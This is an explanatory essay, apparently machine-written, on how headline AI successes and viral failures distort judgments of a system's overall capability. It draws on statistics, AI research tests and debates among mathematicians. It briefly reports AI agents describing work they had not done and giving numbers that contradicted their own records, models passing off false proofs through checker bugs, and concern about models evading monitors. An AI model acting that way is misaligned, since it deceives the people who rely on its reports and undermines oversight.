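# How showcase achievements distort judgments of an AI system's overall capability

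## What is being judged, and how one success is taken as evidence for the rest

In 2026 the strongest AI models were solving famous open problems in mathematics. In its announcement *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI said the model had helped solve long-open problems and scored 98% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems that runs up to research level. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave the same model some of the regular work of their research group, Epoch AI. Its output met about two-thirds of the criteria they apply to a human employee, which they count as a failure. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported that newer models also fell short of the employee standard.

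Someone who knows only that an AI system has solved an open problem in mathematics has to guess how well it does office work. The result comes from one field, but people use it as evidence about everything else the system might do, and sometimes they are right to. It is hard to tell when such a success leads them to rate the whole system too high or overlook a weakness, and when a conspicuous failure leads them to rate it too low.

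### The terms

A *showcase achievement* is a striking, publicised success in one narrow field, such as solving an open problem or putting the first satellite in orbit. An *assessor* is anyone who judges a system's capability, such as a user, buyer, professional evaluator, official or intelligence analyst. *Overall capability* is how well a system performs across the whole range of tasks the assessor cares about.

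The definition of overall capability doesn't specify a range of tasks, because that depends on who is asking. For example, the business professor Ethan Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, takes artificial general intelligence to mean an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that a person can do with a computer. He points out that this excludes physical work, dealings with other people, and most actual jobs. A hospital and a software company could accept the same test results for a model and still disagree about how capable it is overall, without either being wrong.

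A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. GSM8K, a well-known example, has more than eight thousand primary-school word problems. A benchmark score averages over many items, so it is based on more evidence than a single feat, but most benchmarks cover one kind of skill. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* notes that when companies announce a new system, they usually feature the benchmarks on which it beats its competitors, and a score chosen this way is itself a showcase achievement.

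Epoch AI tries to avoid this problem by combining many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, but the ranking of models still depends on the field. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the whole index, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics benchmarks alone, but on software engineering it scored 164 and Fable scored 167.

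A *jagged profile* is a pattern of strengths and weaknesses that is either much more uneven than the human pattern or unlike it. A system no more uneven than a typical person could still have a jagged profile, and surprise people, if its strengths lay where people are weak.

O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase*, traced the short history of the word "jagged" for the American Dialect Society's mailing list. In September 2023 Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Mollick and seven co-authors posted a paper about a field experiment on knowledge workers. They proposed that AI creates a "jagged technological frontier", meaning that it does some tasks easily but can't do others that seem about as difficult. In July 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote of "jagged intelligence" on X, giving the example of a model that could solve complex mathematics problems but got wrong which of 9.11 and 9.9 is larger. Mollick replied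 with a link to the 2023 paper. Karpathy answered that he might have come across it before, and O'Toole thinks it probably did inspire his phrase.

The two phrases differ slightly, since a frontier separates tasks and Karpathy's phrase describes a system. Both, though, depend on people's sense of which tasks are equally difficult. What counts as jagged has also changed. Karpathy's decimal example dates from 2024, and by November 2026 Mollick found that the unevenness of the best models no longer lay in simple errors. When he asked Claude Fable 5.2 to recreate a famously demanding literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941, it first produced an accurate but joyless website, then a childish game. Once Mollick complained, the model fixed each problem in minutes, but it had not identified any of them without prompting. He was unsure whether to blame the model's taste or his own instructions.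 Such a weakness is harder to spot and to score than a wrong answer about decimals.

A *peak* is a task on which a system does far better than its other results suggest, and a *trough* is one on which it does far worse. Both are relative to the system's own record, so its performance in a trough need not be worse than an average person's. One round of testing can show signs of both. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model evaluated by METR had solved. It also occasionally misinterpreted nuanced instructions, and on a more open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success to focus on.

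### Predicting one task from another

Suppose an assessor knows how well a system did on task A and wants to predict how it will do on task B. Put both results on a common scale: z is the number of standard deviations by which a score lies above the average of some reference group. Let r be the correlation between the two tasks in that group. The best straight-line prediction is then

predicted z on B = r × (z on A)

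If the correlation r between A and B is 1, the best prediction for B is as far from the group average as the result on A was. If r is 0, the result on A doesn't help predict B, and the best guess is the group average. When r is between 0 and 1, the prediction for B is closer to the average than the result on A was, which statisticians call regression toward the mean.

If a system's showcase achievement is three standard deviations above average, an assessor who assumes that r is 0.8 will predict a result 2.4 standard deviations above average on task B. If r is really 0.3, the right prediction is 0.9, and the assessor has overrated the system on B by 1.5 standard deviations. These correlations are invented for illustration. The table shows further consequences, assuming that scores are normally distributed and so the actual result on B varies around the prediction with a standard deviation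 of √(1 − r²).

| After a result of z = 3 on task A | Assumed r = 0.8 | True r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted z on task B | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| Scatter around the prediction | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| Share of the group below the predicted score | 99% | 82% |
| Chance of a below-average result on B | 0.003% | 17% |

The last row is the worrying one, because the assessor has nearly ruled out a poor result that would occur about one time in six.

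The most likely reason for using the wrong r is that other people are the only reference group most assessors know well. Human projection, the assumption that what is hard or easy for people is hard or easy for an AI system, applies the human correlation directly to the system. The ability model, the assumption that a single level of ability explains success on all tasks, can do the same. The Yale Review gives one reason to doubt that human correlations transfer. Tests written for people, such as the bar exam, are designed on the assumption that the candidate has not memorised large portions of the internet. A high mark may predict competent legal work among human candidates but predict it much less well for a system trained on that text.

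An assessor who switches the reference group from people to AI systems needs new averages and spreads as well as a new correlation (r), because the prediction can be wrong even when r is right. A score three standard deviations above the average person may be unremarkable among current models, and the average model may be much better or worse than the average person at task B.

This doesn't settle whether showcase achievements mislead. If the tasks an assessor cares about correlate at r = 0.8, a result of 3 on one of them is strong evidence about the others, and someone who assumes a correlation of 0.3 will underrate the system by the same 1.5 standard deviations. Much of the disagreement over AI showcases is about how large r is, for which tasks, and among which systems.

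The formula also assumes that the assessor heard about task A for reasons unrelated to its result. Showcase achievements don't meet this condition, because people decide to publicise them after seeing the results. If a system's scores on 20 tasks are independent draws from one normal distribution, the best score will be, on average, about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. With 100 tasks, it will be about 2.5. An exactly average system could therefore have a result this high to publicise, so a publicised best result is weak evidence of a system's average performance unless the reader also knows how many results it was chosen from.

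A correct proof stays correct however many other problems the system failed on, but selecting it as the showcase makes it weaker evidence of how the system performs on the rest. The evidence is weaker still when the system's profile is jagged, meaning that its results on different tasks are only weakly correlated. If the 20 tasks all correlate with one another at 0.8, the best result lies about 0.84 standard deviations above the system's own average. At 0.3, the gap is about 1.56. Low correlation therefore raises the best result further above the rest, and it also makes that result a weaker guide to them.

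### Three ways to be wrong

An assessor can go wrong about a system in at least three ways, and evidence of one is often mistaken for evidence of another.

Overrating the whole means overestimating the system's average performance across the relevant tasks. This happens when an assessor applies an inflated r to all of those tasks at once, or mistakes a selected best result for a typical one.

An assessor whose overall estimate is exactly right can still miss a particular trough. If all the tasks of the earlier system, with z = 3 on task A, correlate with each other at 0.3, its expected average over a large number of other tasks is 0.9, with a scatter of only about 0.46, since good and bad surprises partly cancel. Any single task has the same expected value but a scatter of 0.95. The system as a whole is then very probably above average, yet three or four out of twenty other tasks will typically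 fall below average, and the result on A doesn't show which. A correct overall estimate is therefore little help to a buyer who needs only one of those tasks.

The remaining error is to underrate a system's overall capability because of a visible failure. The same arithmetic applies, so for a result three standard deviations below average, an assumed r of 0.8 gives a prediction of −2.4 for other tasks when the correct prediction is −0.9. Selection also affects which failures people see, since the worst of 20 independent scores averages 1.87 standard deviations below the mean and absurd mistakes spread easily. Anyone who concluded in 2024, from the mix-up over 9.11 and 9.9, that the model could do no serious mathematics was contradicting Karpathy's observation that such models can also solve complex math problems.

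Each error requires different evidence. To show that people overrate a system as a whole, a researcher must compare their estimates with a measure of its overall capability. Showing that they miss its troughs, the tasks it does badly, only requires comparing their predictions with its results on each task. If people in an experiment are surprised when a model fails an easy question, they have missed a trough, but the experiment may not show whether they overrate the model in general.

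### What depends on the judgment

In deployment, assessors who overrate a system or overlook one of its weak areas give it work that nobody then checks closely enough. If they underrate it, they pay for supervision the work does not need or fail to prepare for what the system can do.

AI safety assessments depend heavily on judgments of capability. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) as "low", up from "very low" in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Its argument starts from the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and the first limitation it lists is that these capabilities might be stronger than the company believes. In October three METR researchers, Jurkovic,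 Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. If assessors have underrated the models, most of the basis for considering the risk low is lost.

The capability estimate was somewhat tentative. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. METR's own June tests of Mythos 5, one of the models the report covers, had failed to put an upper bound on its capabilities because METR did not have enough sufficiently hard tasks ready. On the evidence it had, METR judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.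 With much fuller access, METR's later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

Such estimates are harder when a model's abilities are uneven, because its average ability may not be what matters. A model that is mediocre at most things could still be dangerous if it were unusually good at evading the systems that monitor it, while an otherwise formidable model might do little harm if it were bad at carrying out long plans. An assessor who knows only a model's overall level cannot tell these cases apart.

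Governments faced a comparable problem in the Cold War, when the Soviet Union launched the first satellite and Western analysts had to work out what that implied about the rest of a secretive and unevenly developed country. Some of their conclusions were badly wrong, including the belief in a "missile gap", a Soviet lead in long-range missiles that did not exist. The US Defense Department later specialised in *net assessment*, which compares rivals by weighing their strengths, weaknesses and how these interact, instead of counting single assets. A country with many tanks and no means of repairing them can lose to one with fewer. The parallel with AI models is loose because states hide their weaknesses on purpose, but historians have since been able to check many of the estimates against what the Soviet Union actually had, which is an advantage over anything in the AI record.

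## The view that showcase successes make assessors overrate AI systems

Many AI researchers think that showcase achievements lead people to overrate AI systems, because people judge the machine as they would judge a person who had done the same thing. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has argued this for more than a decade, and his *Mistaking Performance For Competence* (2015) uses chess as an example. A computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and by 2015 dozens of laptop programs had higher ratings than any human had ever reached. Strong human players can explain their moves and teach, but those programs could not explain why a move was good, except that it left the opponent with worse options, and they could help a learner only by playing against them.

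Brooks uses *performance* for how well a system does a given task, and *competence* for the wider ability that a person who performed as well would usually have. People often infer competence from performance, and they are generally right about other people. Brooks (2017) wrote of the same inferences about machines, in *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI*, "We get it wrong all the time." The technology blogger Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes that passage and adds that it fits chatbots well, since we would assume that a person who gave such impressive answers was really smart.

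### The argument step by step

1. Among people, skill at a hard task usually comes with skill at easier related tasks.
2. AI systems acquire their skills in a different way.
3. Assessors who apply the human pattern to an AI system will therefore expect abilities that it lacks.
4. They will be furthest out when the achievement is most impressive.

Karpathy contrasted AI systems with people when he wrote about jagged intelligence in 2024. He said that in the human brain, much knowledge and problem-solving ability is "highly correlated" and improves together from birth to adulthood (Metz, 2026, *How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate*).

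The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains in The Yale Review that language models learn differently from people. A model starts by predicting the next word in vast quantities of text, whereas people seek out information, intervene in the world and care about the results. A system that learns from data can also reach the right answer in a way no expert would. One of her examples is a neural network from 2018 that was highly accurate at telling malignant skin lesions from benign ones in photographs. It relied partly on whether the picture showed a ruler, because rulers appeared often beside malignant lesions but not beside benign ones. A dermatologist with the same score would probably do as well on photographs without rulers, but the network might not.

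The claim that the most impressive successes mislead most follows partly from the prediction formula in the previous section. In that formula, the error from assuming too high a correlation is proportional to the original result, so the overestimate of 1.5 standard deviations after a spectacular result (z = 3) would be only 0.5 after a mildly good one (z = 1).

People are also often impressed by what few humans can do, which is a poor measure of what is hard for a machine. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, noted that researchers at Google DeepMind had called the board game Go one of "the most challenging of domains". The psychologist Gary Marcus objected that charades, which most people find easy, was much harder for AI than Go. Mitchell borrows her explanation from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who pointed out that evolution has had a billion years to perfect perception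 and movement. We do these things so well that we don't notice how difficult they are, so we give a machine too much credit for the abstract reasoning we find hard.

### Earlier versions

The argument is almost as old as AI research. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of the field from the 1960s onwards, described a "first-step fallacy", a term he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. The fallacy is to assume that every improvement in a program, however small, is progress on a continuous path to human-level AI. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards reaching the moon.

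Dreyfus objected to a claim about the future of a field, while Brooks is concerned with what a particular machine can do now. A person can make either mistake without the other. For example, someone might correctly see that a chess program can only play chess and still take it as a sign that general AI is near.

In 2021, Mitchell listed systems that people had hailed as first steps, including the chess computer Deep Blue and IBM's quiz-playing Watson. She also blamed the field's vocabulary. Researchers name benchmarks after the skills they hope to measure, so when a model beat human scores on a "reading comprehension" dataset, a headline said computers were getting better than humans at reading. The dataset tested only a very limited version of that skill. A reader who takes such a label literally overrates the system even without generalizing from one task to another.

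### Current versions

Mitchell argues in a 2026 essay in The Yale Review that one kind of skill often predicts similar skills in humans but not in AI. She cites researchers at Apple who added an irrelevant detail to primary-school word problems, such as that five of the kiwis someone picked were smaller than average. Every model they tested did substantially worse. Those models date from 2025 or earlier, but her other main point doesn't depend on such errors. She argues that people test AI on tasks and then draw conclusions about jobs, which also require someone to see how the tasks fit together and to adapt when things change. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, but ten years later there was a shortage of radiologists.

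The AI researcher François Chollet goes further. "AI does not have general intelligence," he told Metz. "What it has is a lot of different skills." In early 2026, leading models did badly on the ARC-AGI puzzles he designs, although untrained people could solve them. If he is right, a showcase achievement is evidence of one more skill and very little else.

The blogger Jay Kruer made a more specific argument in September 2026, after AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Kruer, in *why i'm still bearish on LLMs after navier-stokes*, calls problems like this "the absolute best case scenario" for AI agents. The statement of the theorem already specifies exactly what counts as success, and mathematicians had scrutinised it for decades. A program called Lean can then check the proof automatically. (Even Lean has had bugs that let models pass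 off false proofs as valid.)

Hardly any office work comes with such a specification, and writing one can take more effort than doing the work. Kruer compares this to processor design, where a typical project has about three specification and validation engineers for every design engineer. Without a specification, people have to review the model's output, and they can't review it as fast as the model writes it. This is a better reason than the arithmetic to think that the most impressive successes mislead most. If AI does its most spectacular work where success is easy to check, which is also where companies can most easily train it, the results that make headlines come from conditions unlike those of most jobs.

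The computer scientists Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also see a "growing chasm" between how AI performs on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones, but they are much less sceptical about the technology than Chollet or Kruer. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They doubt that society will change at the same speed, since people and organisations adapt slowly. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, told a machine-learning conference in July that no milestone in a lab would suddenly put everyone out of work. The year before, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, he and Kapoor had described AI as a "normal" technology, but they also counted electricity and the internet as normal.

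Chollet and Kruer think people misjudge the system, while Kapoor and colleagues also worry about a mistake people could make even if they judged it accurately. The difference matters when interpreting hiring figures. Kruer points out that software firms still employ weak engineers who would score far below the models on current benchmarks. Kruer concludes from this that the models lack real autonomy, and rejects the explanation that firms are just slow to adopt new technology. Kapoor and colleagues would expect slow adoption even if the models could do the work, so hiring figures alone can't show who is right.

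### What the argument predicts

AI systems learn differently from people, but their skills may still be related to one another. Two students can learn French by different methods and both end up able to read a newspaper and order lunch. Only test results can show whether AI systems that succeed at a hard task also tend to succeed at easier ones. The argument also assumes that assessors expect machines' skills to go together as people's do, which psychologists can check by experiment.

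Kapoor and colleagues make the most easily tested prediction, that AI will do much worse on open-ended work than on work with a checkable answer. All three were part of a team that tested it. Kirgis, Kapoor, Schwartz and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, with six days and thousands of dollars of computing for each, and reported the results in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. The researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both, although the agents had done all the engineering without human help. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and their papers scored two and one out of six, according to 虎嗅网's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a report in *Nature*.

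The agents' logs are more informative than their scores. According to AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within a day and finished with more than half of their budget unused. When their automated reviews identified problems that the experts later raised too, the agents mostly added caveats. The team acknowledges that the test covered only two papers, that the reviewers knew an AI had written what they were reading, and that some of the researchers are well known for doubting forecasts of explosive progress. Some outside experts thought that better software around the model would have fixed part of the problem.

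Other tests point the same way:

- Welleck (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, had nine agents write 15 follow-up papers each, on research directions supplied by scientists at US national laboratories. None of the 135 papers met all of the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work that the agent had not done or gave numbers that contradicted its own records.
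- Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gains.
- METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Models Lag on Judgment-Heavy Tasks* (2026).

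This is good evidence that current models are weak at open-ended research, but weaker evidence for the overrating argument, in which a showcase achievement hides failures at *easier* tasks. Original research is hard for people too. A mathematician who had just proved a famous theorem might also write a bad paper if given six days to design a fault detector for neural networks, which was one of the two assignments. The experts who reviewed the agents' papers had spent months on the same questions. Epoch AI's finding that GPT-6 Astra fell short of the standard for its employees is more relevant, because the tasks were part of the group's regular work.

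Direct comparisons with people give more mixed results. Torres (2026), in *No. 036*, describes a twelve-week study in which 936 AI agents produced 936 pieces of research across 35 laboratories. Blind raters compared these with recent human papers and scored the agents' work higher on rigour but lower on novelty and significance. The lower scores fit the idea that AI lacks judgment about what is worth doing, but the agents were still fairly competent. Their high marks for rigour are hard to reconcile with the integrity failures Welleck describes, unless the raters were less able than Welleck to compare each paper with a record of what the agent had done.

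None of these tests shows that the gap is growing, since each covers models from roughly one point in time. To show that, someone would have to give the same kinds of task to successive models and find that performance on open-ended work improves more slowly than performance on mathematics. If it improved as fast, Kapoor and colleagues would be wrong about the chasm.

### Weaknesses that later models overcame

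The best reply to the sceptics is that they have often pointed to weaknesses that the next models no longer had. In April 2021 Mitchell listed "conversational companions" among the technologies that had turned out to be much harder than many people expected, and described carrying on a conversation as one of the hardest challenges for machines. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by 2026 Mitchell was writing that users often treat chatbots as companions, therapists or even romantic partners. Anyone who used her list to predict what AI would not do soon was wrong about conversation within two years, although she had never said that machines would not learn to converse.

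The pattern goes back to at least 1968, when Papert, in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, mocked Dreyfus for saying that a computer-controlled arm could not reasonably be expected to move fast enough to play ping-pong. Metz reported that many of the weaknesses people pointed out in 2024 and early 2025 had gone by April 2026. "The valleys in the technology are closing," the economist Alex Imas told him. Brooks (2026) admits a related oversight in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*. He had predicted in 2018 that the next big thing in AI would arrive no earlier than 2023, but he had no idea it would be language models.

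This record is stronger evidence against the sceptics' forecasts than against their argument that a showcase success doesn't show general ability. DeepMind's Go program never learned to hold a conversation, and the people who refused to credit it with general ability were right about it. Other systems, trained in a different way, later learned to converse. An assessor deciding what to trust a model with today needs to know its current weaknesses, even if they will be gone in a year.

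The reply is much stronger for an assessor planning several years ahead, because a list of current weaknesses goes out of date quickly. It also shows how sceptics can be tempted to defend their general claim by switching to a new example whenever a model masters the old one. Kapoor and colleagues have at least made that harder for themselves by promising to repeat their evaluations regularly with better models.

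## The view that striking successes are good evidence and failures mislead more

An assessor who concentrates on AI systems' weaknesses will tend to underrate the systems if those weaknesses keep disappearing. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thinks many people underrate them. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results from one of its models, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. The next day Aaronson (2026), in *Archive for the ‘Complexity’ Category*, predicted that some people would explain "in patronizing tones why none of this is real", perhaps by calling the problems glorified puzzles or pointing out that the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture from 1859, was still open. Six weeks later Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove it, as Aaronson reported in *The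 stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

People who hold this view think success on a hard task is better evidence about an AI system than failure on an easy one, though they don't deny that these systems have weak spots.

### Shared causes

AI companies improve their models largely by general means, such as more computing power, better training and longer reasoning. When such a change produces a spectacular result, it has probably improved other skills too. The benchmark *OckBench* (2025) gives an example in its scores for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with reasoning switched off and with reasoning at the highest setting.

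| Subject | Reasoning off | Highest setting |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 38% | 100% |
| Science | 35% | 87.5% |
| Mathematics | 15% | 85% |

Someone who saw only the jump in mathematics would have been right to expect jumps in the other two subjects.

The chess computers Brooks wrote about had no such shared cause, because their programmers built them to play chess. But according to Aaronson, OpenAI's October results came from the company's latest general-purpose model, which spent about three hours on each problem. He adds that OpenAI tried the model on about 4,000 problems, so it solved roughly one in ten. Readers can therefore account for the failures, which makes these results better evidence than most showcases.

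In April 2025 Mollick made the broader claim that AI was "already demonstrating general capabilities", including on tasks it had no specific training for (quoted in Willison, 2025). But he also thought it unreliable enough that human experts often had to work out where it could be trusted.

Shared causes can raise every skill and still leave some of them poor. A simple model of this is

score on a task = a + b × c

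where c is the shared input, such as the amount of reasoning, a is the score without it, and b is how much the task benefits. A new peak suggests that c has risen, so every task with a positive b should have improved. Whether a particular task has become good enough depends on its own a and b. The arithmetic tests in *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) required answers correct to 15 significant digits. Between minimal and maximal reasoning, GPT-5 went from 14% to 98% on multiplication, but only from 4% to 34% on standard deviations.

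All three subjects in the table also have answers that a computer can check, so we can't tell from the scores whether reasoning improves judgment or office work as much.

### What a failure leaves open

A correct proof shows that a system can produce such a proof at least once, but a wrong answer to an easy question doesn't show that the system can't answer it, because the tester may have chosen a bad prompt or a low reasoning setting. In multiplication tests, GPT-5 failed about six times in seven with minimal reasoning and about one time in 45 with maximal reasoning.

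This argument is a good reason to give successes more weight when the question is what a system *could* do, as when safety assessors test whether a model could evade its monitors. It is much weaker when someone has to rely on the system every day. A company that uses AI to add up invoices needs the right total each time, with the settings it actually uses.

Coey (2026) observes in *On Jaggedness* that some people prefer to judge AI by its best performance and others by its worst, and in practice the choice is closely related to how capable they think AI is overall. Their jobs may explain part of this. Breunig (2025) argues in *2025 in Review* that people find AI more useful the more their field overlaps with the testable problems that companies train on, and that this gap in perception will cloud discussion. For example, a programmer and a literary editor could use the same model for a year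 and honestly report very different levels of ability.

### Weaknesses that experts expected to last

In 2022, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote that machine learning seemed to fail at simple arithmetic, and that AI was a long way from filling in the details of his informal proofs and verifying them. He quoted this in *Another Step Towards Optiland*, a November 2026 post on the blog Computational Complexity, and admitted that he had failed to imagine that AI would find the proofs themselves in under five years.

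Other expectations failed faster:

- In June 2026 Fortnow complained, in Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), that he could not get an AI to write a complete proof in Lean, the proof-checking program, of even a trivial fact in his field. Four months later OpenAI released its proof of the Unique Games Conjecture with a Lean version.
- In the same June post, he wrote that for every AI proof there were hundreds of problems on which people had tried AI without progress. OpenAI's success rate in October was about one in ten, though on a different set of problems.
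- Gasarch had thought in January 2026 that the Unique Games Conjecture would take another 10 to 20 years, as he recalled in Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026).

These experts follow the subject closely, and all of them were too pessimistic. Still, the examples come from mathematics, where AI has advanced especially fast, and forecasters have little reason to write posts about weaknesses that persist. Mollick wrote in One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI* in December 2025 that very hard mathematics had until recently been beyond AI, but he said in the same passage that AI was bad at relatively simple visual puzzles and at running a vending machine. Helen Toner argued in her October 2025 talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* that AI capabilities would probably remain extremely uneven.

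Sometimes one company's models overcome a weakness that other models still have. *Give the Model a Finger* (2026) tested how many dots in a picture models could count before their accuracy fell below about 80%. The limit was about 7 for GPT-5 mini, a smaller OpenAI model, and about 150 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. An assessor who had seen only one model would misjudge the other.

### What a proof of VP ≠ VNP implies

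Experts can disagree about what a showcase in their own field implies. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP. Two days later, Aaronson felt that a proof of the more famous statement P ≠ NP was not far off, but Fortnow didn't expect to live to see one.

P versus NP is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Fortnow's example is finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group is easy, but nobody knows how to find one much faster than by trying every group. VP versus VNP is the corresponding question for algebraic computations, which use only addition and multiplication.

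The new proofs concern the *permanent* of a square table of numbers. In a table with a and b in the top row and c and d below them, the permanent is ad + bc, while the better-known *determinant* is ad − bc. There are quick methods for computing the determinant of a large table, but the proofs show there are none for the permanent. Anthropic's version shows that a table with n rows needs at least 2^(k(log n)^(4/3)) steps, for some constant k. This eventually outgrows every fixed power of n, since n^m is 2^(m log n).

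Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explained that computer scientists have considered this result a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s. It raised his confidence that P ≠ NP is true only from 95% to 96%. A day later, his confidence that someone would soon prove it rose much more. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, wrote that he now felt "in my bones, for the first time ever" that a proof was near.

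In between, OpenAI had released two more results. One settled how fast large matrices can be multiplied, and the other settled how fast a kind of circuit can compute Fourier transforms, which engineers use to split signals into frequencies. Both included a *lower bound*, a proof that no method can beat a certain speed. P ≠ NP is also a claim that no fast method exists, and Aaronson had never expected the matrix problem to be much easier than P ≠ NP.

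In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Fortnow called the theorem the most important result in his field so far that year. He thought it gave no technique for P versus NP, because circuits that only add and multiply could be much weaker than ordinary computers. For example, trying random inputs is a quick way to test whether such a circuit always outputs zero. The equivalent question about circuits built from logical ANDs and ORs is as hard as any problem in NP. So a proof that a circuit limited to adding and multiplying can't do something quickly doesn't show that an ordinary computer can't.

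Fortnow repeated his prediction in December, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). He wrote that "We really have no good approaches" and compared using language models on the problem to getting many cavemen to work together to reach the moon. Varun Kanade of Oxford also thought that P versus NP would need new methods, according to 张's *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (2026).

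Both men accept the theorem and believe that P ≠ NP is true. Aaronson extrapolates from how quickly AI systems are solving hard problems, whereas Fortnow asks whether the ideas in this proof would work on the next one. A reader named Patrick raised a good objection on Fortnow's blog. If AI can soon do centuries' worth of mathematical research in months, Fortnow has to be equally confident that people wouldn't find a proof in centuries.

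The need for new techniques is an obstacle only if AI can't invent them. Fortnow doubts that it will do so on its own, but there is some evidence against him. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture since about 2009, told her husband, Aaronson, that OpenAI's proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". In June, Fortnow also saw a "huge chasm" between the problems AI was then solving and the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. By late November, AI had solved two of them, Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis.

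Fortnow's more specific argument has held up so far. OpenAI's October release did not include P ≠ NP or certain weaker statements, "surely not for lack of trying", as Aaronson put it. In his June post, Fortnow named some questions that should be far easier than P ≠ NP and predicted that AI would fail at those too. One is to prove that no method can decide in quadratic time whether a logical formula can be true, meaning that the time roughly quadruples when the formula's length doubles. A proof of that would be a much better sign than VP ≠ VNP that P ≠ NP is within reach. Until then, Aaronson has good reason to expect surprises, but not to expect a proof of P ≠ NP soon, and he doesn't claim to know when one will come.

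### How many r's are in "strawberry"?

In mid-2024 people noticed that leading chatbots said there were two r's in "strawberry". *Why AI can't spell 'strawberry'* (TechCrunch, 2024) reported that failures like this became viral memes, and drew a general conclusion from the error: "These things don't have brains." Anyone who relied on that conclusion would have been badly prepared for the proofs of 2026. In January 2025, Language Log's *AI systems still can't count* drew a more careful conclusion from similar mistakes, advising readers to be wary of AI answers on any task that involves counting.

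The usual explanation is that language models don't receive text as letters. Software cuts the text into *tokens*, which may be words, parts of words or single characters, and gives the model a number for each one. Rabe, Clymo and Dong (2026) report in *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* that GPT-4's software cut "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry". A capital letter or a bracket in front can change the split, and they counted 22 different tokens across a small set of variants. The model has to learn the spelling of each token from its training data.

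Tokenization makes counting letters harder, but not impossible. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) notes that a model could learn how many r's each token contains and add them up, which for "strawberry" gives 1 + 0 + 2 = 3. Tokens also may not be the main cause of the mistakes. Uzan and Pinter (2025), in *CharBench*, tested seven models and found that the number of tokens in a word barely predicted whether they counted a letter correctly (average correlation −0.05). The word's length (−0.21) and the true number of occurrences (−0.31) correlated more strongly with accuracy. Tokens had a clearer effect when the models had to locate a letter.

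Uzan and Pinter also found that GPT-4o, one of the chatbots TechCrunch had mocked, counted letters correctly 89% of the time in strings of 4 to 10 characters. "Strawberry" is an unusually hard case because it has ten letters and three r's. People shared the example because the models got it wrong, so it is no more typical of their letter counting than a publicised proof is of their everyday work.

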